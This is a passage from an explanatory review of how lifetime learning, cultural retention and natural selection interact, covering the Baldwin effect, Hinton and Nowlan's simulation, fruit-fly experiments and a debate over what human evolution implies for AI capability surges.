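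Their results also bear on whether growth accelerates. In two sets of runs, they kept loss at 40% and creation at 60%, and let events become more frequent as traits accumulated. When invention made up half of creation, growth levelled off. When it made up only a sixth, and the rest combined or modified existing traits, growth was exponential. A group can invent only ten basic traits in this model, so once it has them all, growth depends on combining and modifying traits faster than it loses them. That limit probably also partly explains why invention had a weak effect in the main results. Still, the comparison shows that two groups can create and lose traits at the same rates, yet growth accelerates only in the one that builds more on its existing traits.

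A later simulation, *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, gives a higher threshold. In populations where social learning was already widespread, large brains and heavy reliance on social learning evolved under many conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate. In populations that began with individual learners, which is a more plausible starting point, accuracy had to be close to 100%. The simulation was deliberately designed to make it hard for social learning to evolve, which may exaggerate the effect. The thresholds in these models measure different things, so they can't be compared directly, and Lewis and Laland note that nobody has measured how accurately different species typically copy. For now, the models can help explain why retention might matter so much, but they can't show how close any real species is to a threshold.

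### Inherited learning compared with selection

Unlike these models, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) directly compares inherited learning with natural selection by examining how quickly a population recovers when its environment changes.

In Lo and Zhao's framework, every generation meets one of two conditions, and each animal takes one of two actions. For example, years might be wet or dry, and birds might nest high or low. Only high nests survive a wet year, and only low nests survive a dry one. A lineage that always nests high does very well until the first dry year, which wipes it out. If a proportion p of years are wet, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run builds a proportion p of its nests high. A lineage with any other split grows more slowly, and they measure how fast this shortfall in growth shrinks after p changes.

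Suppose p rises permanently from 0.5 to 0.8. A few birds already build 80% of their nests high, while the rest still build 50% high. Each generation, the well-adapted lineage has an average advantage in logarithmic growth of

D = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.193

so the ratio of its numbers to the other lineage's typically rises by about 21%. Under selection alone, birds never change the habits they inherit, and the population adapts only because one lineage replaces the other. Its shortfall then shrinks at a long-run rate of 2D, or about 32% a generation. The factor of two arises because, close to the best split, halving the distance from it cuts the shortfall to a quarter.

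With inherited learning, the badly adapted birds also close a share λ (lambda) of the remaining distance each generation, and their offspring start from there. The distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ a generation, so the shortfall shrinks at a long-run rate of

−2 log(1 − λ)

This is faster than 2D if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−D), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. In the example, the threshold is about 0.175.

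λ combines how much a bird learns in its life with how faithfully it passes the result on. If we treat λ as the product of the two, a bird that learned the perfect split but passed on a tenth of its improvement would have a λ of 0.1, whether it took a week to learn the split or an hour. Once animals learn everything about a problem in one lifetime, only better transmission can raise λ further.

A population can adapt more slowly with weak inherited learning than with selection alone. As the badly adapted birds improve, their disadvantage shrinks and selection against them weakens. The well-adapted lineage stops spreading before it has taken over, and the rest of the improvement has to come from learning, which is slow. Lo and Zhao simulated a change in p from 0.4 to 0.6, with one animal in 10,000 well adapted at the start. Selection alone took about 145 generations to reduce the shortfall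 to 1% of its initial size. Inherited learning took 22 generations with λ = 0.1 but 223 with λ = 0.01.

The long-run rates leave out the time selection needs to take effect. A well-adapted lineage that starts as a tiny share q of the population takes roughly ln(1/q)/D generations to become common enough to make much difference. In the example with p rising to 0.8, this takes 48 generations if one bird in 10,000 is well adapted and 72 if one in a million is. If no bird is, selection can do nothing, because Lo and Zhao leave out mutation. Inherited learning avoids this delay because every bird can improve.

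Because of this delay, inherited learning can bring recovery sooner than selection even when λ is below the threshold. With λ at 0.1 and one bird in 10,000 well adapted, their equations imply that inherited learning removes 99% of the shortfall in about 24 generations, while selection alone needs about 60. Selection has the higher long-run rate, but when useful variants are rare, even modest retention can produce most of the recovery before that rate matters.

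Lo and Zhao also consider agents that search. Each generation, an agent makes n variants of its current behaviour, each of which closes a random part of the remaining distance, up to a share ρ (rho). It keeps the best one and then learns as before. The search adds 2G to the long-run rate, where G is the average logarithmic gain from the best variant. In the most favourable case, where ρ is 1,

G = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

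This gives a rough idea of how much more trials per generation help. Going from one variant to a billion raises the gain from 1 to about 21. If a single variant can close at most half the distance, the benefit of adding variants diminishes sooner. In the simulation with λ = 0.1, for example, recovery took 6.2 generations with one variant, 4.1 with five and 3.7 with twenty.

The comparison understates what a long chain of learning can do, because these variants all start from the same behaviour, whereas a brain can start each attempt from where the last one ended. In the model, learning always moves towards a fixed best behaviour that no animal can improve on, but Lo and Zhao find that with a wrong evaluation target, search only speeds up the approach to the wrong behaviour. The model describes how fast a population catches up with a change. A surge, in which a lineage keeps going past anything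 it could do before, requires something more, such as L rising with K.

### Retention as the explanation of the human surge

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope attributes the surge in human capability to culture, which lets people pass some of what they know to the next generation. In most other species, only genetic changes carry over, and what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Pope compares cultural transmission to knowledge distillation, a machine learning technique in which one model learns from another's output. Children learn from better material than their parents had, because their parents have already sorted through some of the world for them.

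On this account, Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. A brain makes 1.2 billion updates for each step of selection. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns becomes a lasting part of culture, that is still equivalent to 120,000 updates per step.

The result depends on the assumed share of 1/10,000, which Pope meant to be cautious. A share of one in a million would give a ratio of 1,200. The calculation also treats the stored knowledge as permanent, which means setting d to zero in the store model. If the stock lost half its contents every generation, it would level off at twice what one generation adds, however many updates that was. The figure of 100,000 therefore describes the size of the contributions, and whether they accumulate depends on how well people keep them.

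Pope's account is a nearly pure form of the trigger reading of the speed explanation. Pope writes that steady improvements in brains mattered little before culture, because nothing accumulated from one life to the next. Once people could pass knowledge on, they could keep the enormous amount of learning that each generation had been losing. On this reading, the surge came when people began to retain knowledge, and they had so much to retain because lifetime learning is fast.

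Pope concludes that AI training has no comparable reserve. Developers do not run a learner for billions of steps, delete it, and make one small change to the design of the next. They train each new model from scratch, but with far more computation than the last. If each model used ten times as much computation as its predecessor, perfectly reusing what was spent on every earlier model would add only 11% to the newest model's total.

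### Animals that pass things on and did not surge

The AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit finds this history implausible. Passing on what an animal has learned is so useful that ways of doing something like it have evolved many times. Parents teach their young, and the young imitate them. Mothers affect their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb. Animals also pass on helpful microbes, chemical marks that alter how genes work, and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. Kulveit argues that if any species could have gained hugely by passing on a little more of its learning, some other species should have done so long ago.

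Kulveit's best example is the mirror neuron, which fires both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it. About a tenth of the neurons in certain areas of the monkey cortex are mirror neurons. Kulveit takes them to be machinery for a great deal of imitation, so monkeys seem equipped to copy far more than they do.

Kulveit suggests that our ancestors, like other animals, already passed on as much of what they learned as was worthwhile, until some other change made it worthwhile to pass on more. The change may have been an innovation such as language, much as a modem lets an old telephone line carry more data without any change to the wire. Humans then evolved to learn more from each other. On this view, the unusual ability of human children to absorb culture could be a result of the increase in cultural transmission rather than its cause, just as dogs became more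 docile than wolves as a result of domestication.

Pope replied that these channels were already close to saturated in other animals. Each generation gets a benefit from its mother's hormones or its parents' example, on top of its genes, but that benefit stays the same from one generation to the next. Such channels therefore add to what a lineage knows without making its knowledge grow faster. Human culture did make it grow faster, because the amount that people passed on kept rising.

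The store model produces this pattern. A species whose store levels off at 20 items does inherit learning and gains from it every generation, but it never surges. Pope is right that the existence of non-genetic channels does not refute the retention account. But calling the channels saturated only describes the plateau and does not explain what caused it. Kulveit answered that mirror neurons could carry much more than they do, so capacity is unlikely to be the limit.

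Enquist and colleagues' work on cultural parents suggests how both could be partly right. A species might be good at imitation and still lose its skills if each animal that has a skill passes it to fewer than one other on average. Kulveit similarly describes culture as starting when ideas began to spread to more than one new brain for each brain that held them. A small change could take a species past that threshold, such as slightly better copying, a few more adults to learn from, or a language that makes the same lesson easier to follow. That would explain why social learning is common but surges are rare, without requiring our ancestors to have been exceptional imitators beforehand.

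It also means that speed explains less than Pope's calculation suggests. Monkeys learn within their lifetimes too, at brain speeds much like ours, so learning's speed advantage over natural selection cannot explain why our ancestors crossed the threshold and monkeys did not. Fast learning could still explain, as Pope holds, why so much followed, but that also depended on what there was to discover. Kulveit points to fire, which let people spend less energy on digestion, and to trade and cooperation. Some of these might have brought large gains to any species that acquired them, even one that learned slowly.

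In reply to such points, Pope granted that rapid progress probably needed other conditions too, such as brains that pay enough attention to other members of the species and a life that is not purely aquatic. Pope still considers the reserve of unused learning necessary, but no longer treats it as sufficient. This change moves the account partly from the trigger reading towards the conditions reading, which makes it easier to defend but means it predicts less. If retention has to coincide with several other conditions, finding a species that retains some of its learning is little help in predicting whether that species will surge.

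### Choosing what to keep

People who pass on what they learn pass on mistakes as well as discoveries. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes argues against Pope that this achieves little unless people also select the good ideas and build on them.

To add selection to the store model, suppose that one in ten new items is sound. With ten new items a generation and d at 0.01 for all of them, the store settles at 100 sound items and 900 unsound ones. If people learn twice as fast, it settles at 200 and 1,800, and someone who takes an item at random is no more likely to get a sound one. Now suppose people learn at the original speed and still lose only 1% of the sound items each generation, but discard half of the unsound ones. The store settles at 100 sound items and 18 unsound ones. It is much smaller but far more useful, because most of its items are now sound.

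Some forgetting therefore helps, which complicates the emphasis on accurate copying. Lewis and Laland found the same problem in their simulations, even though their groups tended to lose the least useful traits first. When groups rarely lost traits and often modified them, they built up many poor versions and never settled on a best one.

Byrnes distinguishes two ways to judge an idea. One is to test it against the world, which is all natural selection can do. The other, which Byrnes calls discernment, is to sense whether the idea is plausible and fits with everything else one knows. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in, though they received no new data and no machine checked their proofs. As they work, they also get better at judging which ideas deserve more time.

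Speed is more useful to people with good judgement, because they spend less of their time waiting for results. They can choose more informative tests, and Byrnes notes that some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement.

Byrnes's third ingredient, open-ended accumulation, corresponds to L rising with K. Scientists remove discredited ideas from textbooks, and the next generation starts from the improved version. Without this step, a community could pass on sound ideas accurately for ever but add to them only at a constant rate. In this account, speed is a multiplier. It increases the number of new ideas, and the number of sound ones in fields where judgement is good, but it cannot replace any of the three ingredients.

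Byrnes argues that most intellectual progress uses both tests and human judgement. He imagines a sceptic who gives judgement less credit, because fields without clear tests, such as moral philosophy and economics, seem to have made the least progress in fifty years. Military strategy changes after defeats, and business practice after bankruptcies. Byrnes sees some truth in the objection but considers it far too strong. Mathematics supports Byrnes, although mathematicians can check one another's proofs line by line, which economists arguing about a recession cannot do. When people can't soon test an idea or check the reasoning behind it, faster learning mostly gives them more ideas to disagree about.

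## How learning speeds up or slows down genetic evolution

Learning affects which parents leave the most offspring, even when the offspring inherit nothing their parents learned. A bird that learns to open a new kind of seed may survive a winter that kills its neighbours, and its chicks inherit any genes that made the skill easy to learn. If selection keeps favouring the birds that learn the skill soonest, their descendants may eventually be able to open the seed without learning how. James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan both proposed a process of this kind in 1896. In the *Baldwin effect*, learning that is not inherited speeds up the genetic evolution of the learned trait.

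Learning can also slow genetic evolution down. If every bird learns within a day to open the seeds, those with the most helpful genes do hardly any better than the rest. In this *hiding effect*, learning masks genetic differences and so weakens selection on them.

Learning can speed up genetic evolution or slow it down. The net result depends on which effect is stronger and how each changes as learning gets faster. If fast learning always sped up genetic evolution, a large gap in speed between learning and natural selection might produce a surge in capability even in a species that passes on nothing it learns.

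### A problem with one right answer

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrates the Baldwin effect with a simple computer simulation. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network is useful only if all 20 are right. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. A 1 makes the connection permanently right, a 0 makes it permanently wrong, and a ? leaves a switch for the organism to set during its life.

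The computer scientist Richard Belew repeated the simulation and gave its settings in full. As Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, describes it, the population has 1,000 organisms. At the start, half of all genes are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. Each generation then goes through three steps:

1. Every organism sets its switches at random, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it finds the right combination. An organism with even one 0 can never find it.
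2. An organism that needs g trials gets a fitness of 1 + 19 × (1,000 − g)/1,000. Finding the answer at once gives a fitness of almost 20, and never finding it gives 1.
3. Fitter organisms become parents more often. Each offspring combines the genes of two parents, and the switch settings that the parents found die with them.

Without learnable genes, there are 2^20 (about a million) possible combinations, and an organism with 19 correct connections is no fitter than one with none. Selection therefore can't favor organisms that are closer to the solution, and Hinton and Nowlan never saw it solve the problem alone. Even if an organism were born with the right combination, mating with almost any other organism would break it up.

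Learning makes partial solutions valuable. Belew's formulas give the average fitness of organisms with different numbers of learnable genes, assuming that all their other genes are correct:

| Learnable genes | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.29 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.87 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 19.39 |
| 0 | 100% | 20 |

An organism with nine learnable genes is 48% fitter than one with ten, so selection now favours each additional correct gene.

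In Belew's runs, the population barely changed at first. Only about three of the first 1,000 organisms are expected to have no 0s, and some of those never guess the combination. The few that succeed usually mate with organisms that carry 0s, so most of their offspring fail. Eventually two successful organisms mate, their offspring also tend to succeed, and within a few generations the population changes completely. Houghton (2024) writes in *Cooperation as well as learning* that the 0s disappeared from the original simulation at about generation 20.

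Twenty generations contain only 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million possible combinations, but those organisms had up to 20 million learning trials among them. The population still had to search, but it did much of the searching through learning. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a learning trial can help evolution almost as much as producing and testing a whole new organism, and takes much less time and energy. This is good evidence that the number of learning updates within a lifetime can matter to genetic evolution.

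The 1s never fully replaced the learnable genes (marked ?). In Belew's longest run, about 30% of genes were still learnable after 500 generations. An organism with five learnable genes is only a little over 3% fitter than one with six, because both find the answer within a few dozen trials. So the hiding effect appears in the same simulation as the Baldwin effect, once learning has become easy.

Houghton obtained a similar result without learning. In his simulation, 1,024 agents form random groups of four, and a group succeeds if at least one member has the correct form of each of the 20 genes. Unsuccessful groups reshuffle, up to 20 times a generation. The average number of correct genes per agent started at six, rose quickly to 16 and then climbed slowly towards 20. Cooperation also let selection favour partial solutions, with up to 20 rounds a generation instead of the 1,000 trials used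 for learning.

Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose a problem that selection alone could not solve. They say that the Baldwin effect is of little interest to biologists who think that, in natural problems, each small genetic improvement already raises fitness by itself. Their simulated organisms also recognise the right network as soon as they find it. Real animals would need a proxy signal to do this, and that signal would have to evolve first.

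### Why more learning can weaken selection

The effect of learning on selection depends on which animals gain most from it. Suppose that type A birds hatch able to open two kinds of seed, type B birds hatch able to open four, and birds leave offspring in proportion to the number of kinds they can open. Type B birds then leave twice as many offspring as type A birds. If one bird in a thousand is type B at the start, about half the population is type B after about ten generations.

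Suppose both types learn to open six more kinds of seed. Type A can then open eight and type B ten, so type B's advantage falls to 25%, and type B takes about 31 generations to reach half the population. But if the seeds a bird can already open help it work out others, type A might learn only one more kind and type B eight. Their totals would then be three and twelve, and type B would need only five generations.

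If w is a type's fitness without learning and w′ its fitness with learning, then learning speeds up selection for type B when

w′(B) / w(B) > w′(A) / w(A)

Learning speeds up genetic evolution only if it raises the fitness of better genotypes by a larger proportion than that of worse ones. If learning adds the same amount to everyone's fitness, it narrows the relative difference between genotypes and slows selection. Ingo Paenke, Bernhard Sendhoff and Tadeusz Kawecki gave a general version of this condition in 2007, in which learning speeds up evolution if it makes the logarithm of fitness rise more steeply with the quality of the genes, and slows it if it makes the rise less steep.

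The condition helps explain why earlier models disagreed. *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004) cites models by Giles Mayley and Lauren Ancel in which learning can speed evolution up or slow it down, depending on their assumptions about fitness and the limits of learning. *Learning and evolution* (Pagliuca, 2023) cites 13 studies in which learning accelerated evolution and nine in which it gave no advantage. It adds that nobody has successfully applied Hinton and Nowlan's method to a realistic problem, such as evolving a robot for a task that evolution alone cannot solve.

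Learning can speed up or slow down evolution in the same population, depending on how much learning occurs. In *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* (1990), Keesing and Stork evolved 200 small networks to recognise the first five letters of the alphabet. Genes set each network's connections at birth, and the network then trained on examples. Its fitness was the number of letters it could recognise after training, but its offspring inherited only its genes, not what it had learned.

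Keesing and Stork illustrate the result with two networks learning to recognise five letters. At birth, network A recognises one letter and network B two, although A's connections are closer to those needed to recognise all five. Selection without learning therefore favours B, the network with the worse genes. After some training, A recognises four letters and B still two, so selection favours A. After much more training, both recognise all five, and selection no longer favours either.

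In Keesing and Stork's full simulation, networks given an average of 20 training examples each had much better genes after 100 generations than networks that did no learning. With 500 examples, every network became perfect, and the genes evolved more slowly than at any other setting. Evolution was fastest when each network got a random number of examples between 0 and 40. Some networks then received very little training, which exposed poor genes that more training would have hidden.

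The time spent learning also matters. Type A birds might learn to match type B's diet but lose a week of feeding while they practise, so selection would still favour birds that hatch with the skill. In *Evolutionary Le Chatelier's Principle*, Hatakeyama (2026) models a similar drawback of plasticity, which is any ability an animal has to change its traits in response to its surroundings. The model starts from the Price equation, a general formula for how a population's average traits change, and separates a fast change in the trait from a slow change in the genes.

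In his main example, an animal has an inherited baseline y but can express a different trait x. If α (alpha) is the best value in the current environment, its fitness is

F = −(s/2)(x − α)² − (c/2)(x − y)²

where s is the strength of selection on the trait and c is the cost of departing from the baseline. When the environment changes, the trait moves a fraction s/(s + c) of the way to the new best value at once. The genes then follow, and cover about 63% of their distance in a time

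τ = (1/V)(1/s + 1/c)

where V is the genetic variation in the population. With s and c both at 1, the immediate response covers half the change and τ is 2/V. If c falls to 0.01, the response covers 99% of it, but the genes take about 50 times as long. If the response costs nothing, they never catch up. Hatakeyama's simulations of 10,000 individuals agreed with these predictions.

The formula for τ does not include the speed of the immediate response. Hatakeyama assumes only that the response is much faster than genetic change, and treats it as instantaneous. A response a billion times faster than genetic change would therefore have the same effect as one a thousand times faster, if both reduced fitness equally. He leaves learning for a future extension of the model, so the result may not apply to learning that takes up much of an animal's life.

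### Simulated animals with inherited goals

Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms could recognize the right answer when they found it, but the animals that David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated in 1991 had to evolve a way to judge how they were doing. These animals lived on a grid with plants to eat, predators to avoid, and trees to shelter in. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt this world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* because the original report omitted many of the simulation's settings and gave no statistical tests.

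Each animal inherits two networks. The action network chooses which way to move, and the evaluation network scores the animal's situation. If the score rises after a move, the animal becomes more likely to make that move in similar situations, and if the score falls, less likely. Learning changes only the action network. The evaluation network stays fixed for life, so the proxy signals it supplies can improve only through selection.

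In Ackley and Littman's original runs, populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. The Baldwin effect appeared in runs of more than three million steps, where early animals had to learn to approach plants and their descendants did so by instinct. Ackley and Littman also found what they called shielding, in which good instincts protected animals with badly adapted evaluation networks from selection, so selection missed genetic differences in the learning system itself.

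Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran each version 4,000 times and recorded how many steps passed before the last animal died, up to a limit of 2,000. They also tested animals that used short lists of adjustable rules in place of neural networks. The average survival times, in steps, were:

| | Neural networks | Lists of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
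| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

Adding learning to evolution kept the populations with neural networks alive for 239 more steps, while adding evolution to learning kept them alive for only 61 more. Populations with evolution alone died out sooner than those with fixed random networks (905 steps) and even those that moved at random (864 steps). These runs were probably too short for selection to achieve much, and far too short to test the Baldwin effect. They do show that fast learning can help well before selection has had time to.

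However, replacing the neural networks with rules gained 202 steps, even though both kinds of animal could learn after every move. Rule-based animals that learned but did not evolve also outlasted neural-network animals that did both. As with Singh and colleagues' foraging agents, learners with the same gap in speed between learning and evolution performed very differently.

### Fruit flies that learned which fruit to avoid

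Mery and Kawecki tested how learning affects selection in living animals. They let fruit flies lay their eggs on either of two jellies, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. They bred some lines of flies only from eggs laid on the orange jelly and others only from eggs laid on the pineapple jelly.

Half of these lines also had a chance to learn. Each generation, 150 flies from each line laid eggs during three periods of three hours. In the first period, Mery and Kawecki put bitter quinine in the jelly that the learning lines were meant to avoid. They left it out of the other two periods, and bred the next generation mainly from eggs laid in the third. A fly that remembered the bitter taste would lay more of its eggs on the jelly from which eggs were taken for breeding. The remaining lines were never exposed to quinine, so only flies with a suitable inborn preference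 had an advantage. The experiment began with eight lines of each kind and lasted 47 generations, or nearly two years.

After 23 and 46 generations, Mery and Kawecki measured the inborn preferences of flies from every line by testing them without quinine. Among the lines bred for orange, those that could learn had evolved a weaker inborn preference for orange than those that could not. Learning had slowed genetic evolution in these lines, as the hiding effect predicts.

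In the lines bred for pineapple, learning had the opposite effect. The original flies laid 42% of their eggs on pineapple. After 46 generations, the lines without learning still laid 41–43% there, while the lines with learning laid 45–52%. An insecticide accident at generation 27 had killed 14 of the 39 lines in the experiment, leaving four pineapple lines with learning and four without. The difference at generation 46 was statistically significant only when Mery and Kawecki combined the second and third periods, although at generation 23 it was significant in the third period alone.

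Mery and Kawecki suggest that learning may have narrowed the differences between flies in the orange lines and widened them in the pineapple lines, but they had no measurements to test this. They also consider a social explanation. Female flies like to lay where others have laid, so a fly with an inborn taste for pineapple might still lay on the orange jelly if others had. If learning led the others to lay on pineapple instead, that fly's genes would have more effect on where it laid. Neither explanation fits easily with their finding that by the third period, when selection acted, the pineapple lines showed no detectable response to quinine in the orange jelly. Learning may have had a stronger effect earlier in the experiment, or in only a few flies.

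Flies from one original population had the same single lesson each generation, yet learning slowed genetic evolution in one direction and sped it up in the other. This result is hard to reconcile with any rule that depends on speed alone.

The ability to learn also evolved. The original flies showed no detectable response to the quinine training, but by generation 46 both kinds of learning line responded clearly. This happened even though the best choice for each line stayed the same in every generation, whereas biologists usually expect selection to favour learning where conditions keep changing. Learning was still useful because the flies' inborn preferences remained far from perfect.

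### Networks evolved to learn faster

Selection can also make learning more efficient. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) evolved neural networks by training each one briefly, scoring its performance, and breeding from the best. The next generation inherited the connection weights its parents had before training, with small random changes, and so inherited nothing its parents had learned.

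One task was to balance a pole on a moving platform. Ordinary training and ordinary evolution each produced networks that kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, the networks kept it up for only about five steps, no better than untrained ones. But their choices of when to push left or right matched those of the successful networks far more often than chance would predict.

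In a second task, the networks had to learn the attributes of various plants and animals. Their performance at birth did not improve over 4,000 generations. But when Midler and Pan Vazquez trained the networks fully, those from the last generation needed 148 passes through the data, while networks that had not evolved needed 1,597. Both groups used the same training method, so each pass achieved about eleven times as much in the evolved networks.

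The journal eLife published *Evolution imposes an inductive bias* with its reviews, and Midler and Pan Vazquez have not revised it. One reviewer argues that the method was already known. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms also passed on only their starting state, and in 2020 Song and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find starting weights that train quickly. Another reviewer asks for a comparison in which networks train briefly, receive random changes and repeat the process without selection. Until someone runs it, it is unclear how much of the elevenfold gain comes from selection. The results may also depend heavily on how much each generation trains, because with no training the method becomes ordinary evolution, which solved both tasks.

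These experiments concern the effect of evolution on learning more than the effect of learning on evolution. They suggest that an outer loop can greatly improve an inner loop without making the inner loop update more often.

### Whether faster learning could start a surge

Hinton and Nowlan's simulation produced the closest thing to a surge in this research. When Belew ran it, average fitness stayed low for several generations and then rose steeply. Every organism had 1,000 learning trials from the first generation onward, so the gap in speed between learning and natural selection was the same before and after the rise. The rise began when successful organisms started to mate with one another, and Belew found that its timing varied considerably between runs with the same settings.

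The organisms needed enough trials for this to happen. With just ten trials, an organism would have a good chance of success only if it had about three learnable genes or fewer, and almost none of the first generation had so few. The rise therefore depended on the speed of learning, as well as on a way to recognise success and a population that could combine good genes.

Beyond that point, extra speed helps less and less. An organism that guesses at random can manage about log₂(n) learnable genes in n trials, or about 10 genes in a thousand trials, 20 in a million and 30 in a billion. Better learning methods would do more with the same number of trials, but they would also bring on the hiding effect sooner.

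With a billion trials, close to Pope's estimate of the human speed gap, an organism with 20 learnable genes would have an average fitness of 19.98, while one born with every connection correct would have 20. Selection would still remove the 0s, but it would hardly favour a 1 over a ?. Every generation would have to learn the whole network again. With 1,000 trials, the organism born with the right network is almost 20 times as fit as the one that has to learn all of it, so selection can favour 1s over ?s much more strongly.

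Most of these models also limit how well any organism can perform, for example to 20 correct connections or five recognised letters. Learning affects how soon the genes approach that limit. None of the models predicts that a lineage will keep getting more capable simply because its members learn faster.

The Baldwin effect could still have contributed to a surge. Mery and Kawecki's flies evolved better learning in fewer than 50 generations, and selection might similarly improve an animal's ability to copy others. More accurate copying could then take a species past the point where its skills start to accumulate. In that case, fast learning would have helped retention evolve, but the surge would still have depended on retention.

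## Environments that change faster than genes can follow

In most models of the Baldwin effect, the problem stays the same for hundreds of generations, long enough for a genetic solution to evolve. Many of the problems animals face don't last that long. The psychologist Henry Plotkin and his colleague John Odling-Smee argued that selection can't respond to change within a generation. At conception, an animal gets the genes that worked for its ancestors. If a drought begins halfway through its life, selection can only alter the mix of genes in the next generation, and by then the drought may be over. Plotkin called this the uncertain futures problem.

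Rapid environmental change provides the strongest biological argument for speed as an explanation of human capability. Natural selection updates once a generation, so it cannot follow a change that comes and goes within a generation, however large the population. Lifetime learning often can, because it updates every second.

### How far behind the genes fall

Biologists often model a changing environment as a best value that moves, such as the best date for a bird to lay its eggs. The *lag* is the distance between where an adapting process is and the moving target it follows. Suppose the best value moves a distance k each generation, and selection closes a share r of the remaining distance. The lag d, measured just before selection acts, then changes according to

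d(next) = (1 − r)d + k

The lag grows until selection closes as much distance each generation as the target adds. At that point rd = k, so

d = k/r

With k = 0.05 and r = 0.025, the lag settles at 2 units. The population then evolves as fast as its environment changes but stays 2 units behind. A unit is one standard deviation of the trait, so about two-thirds of the animals are within one unit of the average.

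The share r is larger when the population has more genetic variation and when selection is stronger. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* explains that weak selection can therefore be dangerous, because it lets a population fall far from the best value before the pressure to change is strong enough for the population to keep pace with the environment. If the average animal then leaves fewer than one surviving offspring, the population dies out.

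*Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (Pagel, Gardner and Meade, 2025) estimated what pace real populations could sustain by simulating 120,000 populations of 1,000 animals each, with genetic variation, mutation and selection chosen to resemble measurements from the wild. Half the populations died out within about 141 generations, and only 5% survived all 240,000. The survivors typically changed by 3% of a standard deviation per generation, or about 2% after an adjustment for their unusually high mutation rates. At 2%, a change of one standard deviation takes fifty generations, or a thousand years if each generation lasts twenty years. The 5% rate in the example above is faster than most of these populations could have sustained.

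### Adding learning to the model

The following derivation uses the lag model to work out what happens if the animals in the example start to learn. The results are not measurements from any species.

Suppose an animal at distance x from the best value has a fitness, compared with a perfectly adapted animal, of

exp(−x²/2ω²)

where ω (omega) measures how far it can stray before its fitness falls much. The share of the distance that selection closes is then r = V/(ω² + 1), where V is the genetic variance and the 1 is the total variance of the trait. With V at 0.5 and ω² at 19, r is 0.025, as before.

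If every animal learns enough in its lifetime to close half its remaining distance, an animal born at distance x behaves as if it were at x/2, so its fitness is exp(−x²/8ω²). This has the same effect on selection as quadrupling ω². When selection is weak (ω² much larger than 1), r falls to about a quarter of its former value. This hiding effect therefore raises the genetic lag from 2 units to about 8.

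Learning still helps at first. When it appears, the genes are 2 units behind the best value, but the animals' behaviour is only 1 unit behind. The genetic lag then grows. After about 65 generations it reaches 4 units, and behaviour is again 2 units behind, no better than before the animals could learn. Eventually the genes are 8 units behind and behaviour is 4 units behind.

Once the genes are 8 units behind, a typical learner has 66% of the fitness of a perfectly adapted animal, but a non-learner would have only 19%. Selection therefore keeps favouring learners, even though the population would be better adapted if none of its members had ever learned.

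Better learning delays the reversal. If the animals could close 90% of the distance, their behaviour would stay closer to the best value than before for about 380 generations, although it would end up even further away. This assumes that the target keeps moving in one direction and that learning remains equally effective however far behind the genes fall, which becomes doubtful over such long periods. Selection might also improve the animals' learning in the meantime. If the environment swings back and forth instead, the large lag may never build up.

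### Birds that shift their laying dates

Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about plasticity. In their model, plasticity also weakens selection, but the benefit of bringing animals closer to the best trait value outweighs this effect.

In the worked example, learning helps the worst-adapted animals most, which narrows the differences that selection acts on. Chevin and colleagues instead assume that a change in the environment shifts every animal's trait by the same amount. If warmer springs make all the birds in a wood lay five days earlier, birds that are genetically inclined to lay early still lay before the others. Suppose this shift covers half of each change in the best value. The genes then follow a target that moves only 0.025 units a generation, while r stays the same, so the lag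 falls from 2 units to 1. Real learning could resemble either model, since a bird that uses spring temperature as a cue is closer to theirs, while one that keeps trying until it finds the best food is closer to the worked example.

Chevin and colleagues also derived the fastest change that a population can survive. In degrees of warming per year, it is

fastest change = V/|B − b| × √(2Rγ/T)

where B is how far the best value of the trait moves for each degree, b is how far the animals' own trait moves without genetic change, γ (gamma) is the strength of selection towards the best value, R is the yearly growth rate of a perfectly adapted population, and T is the length of a generation in years.

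Measurements of the great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, can be used in this formula. The parents have to time their laying so that their chicks can feed on a brief spring glut of caterpillars. Vedder, Bouwhuis and Sheldon (2013), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity in Adaptation*, used 51 years of records and found that the caterpillars peak 5.3 days earlier for each degree of warming. An individual female lays about 5 days earlier for each degree, so she makes nearly the whole adjustment herself. With these figures, the population could survive warming of up to 0.47°C a year. If individual birds could not adjust, the limit would be 0.028°C a year, slightly less than the 0.030°C that climate scientists projected for the area under high emissions.

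Long generations lower the limit directly, and also indirectly because animals with long generations tend to have slow-growing populations. Vedder and colleagues cite a relationship between generation length and population growth rate across 13 bird species. If a bird with a twenty-year generation fitted that relationship and otherwise resembled the great tits, it could survive warming of only 0.003°C a year without adjusting its laying date, and 0.049°C a year with the great tits' adjustment. Long-lived animals therefore have the most to gain from changing within their lifetimes, as expected under the speed explanation.

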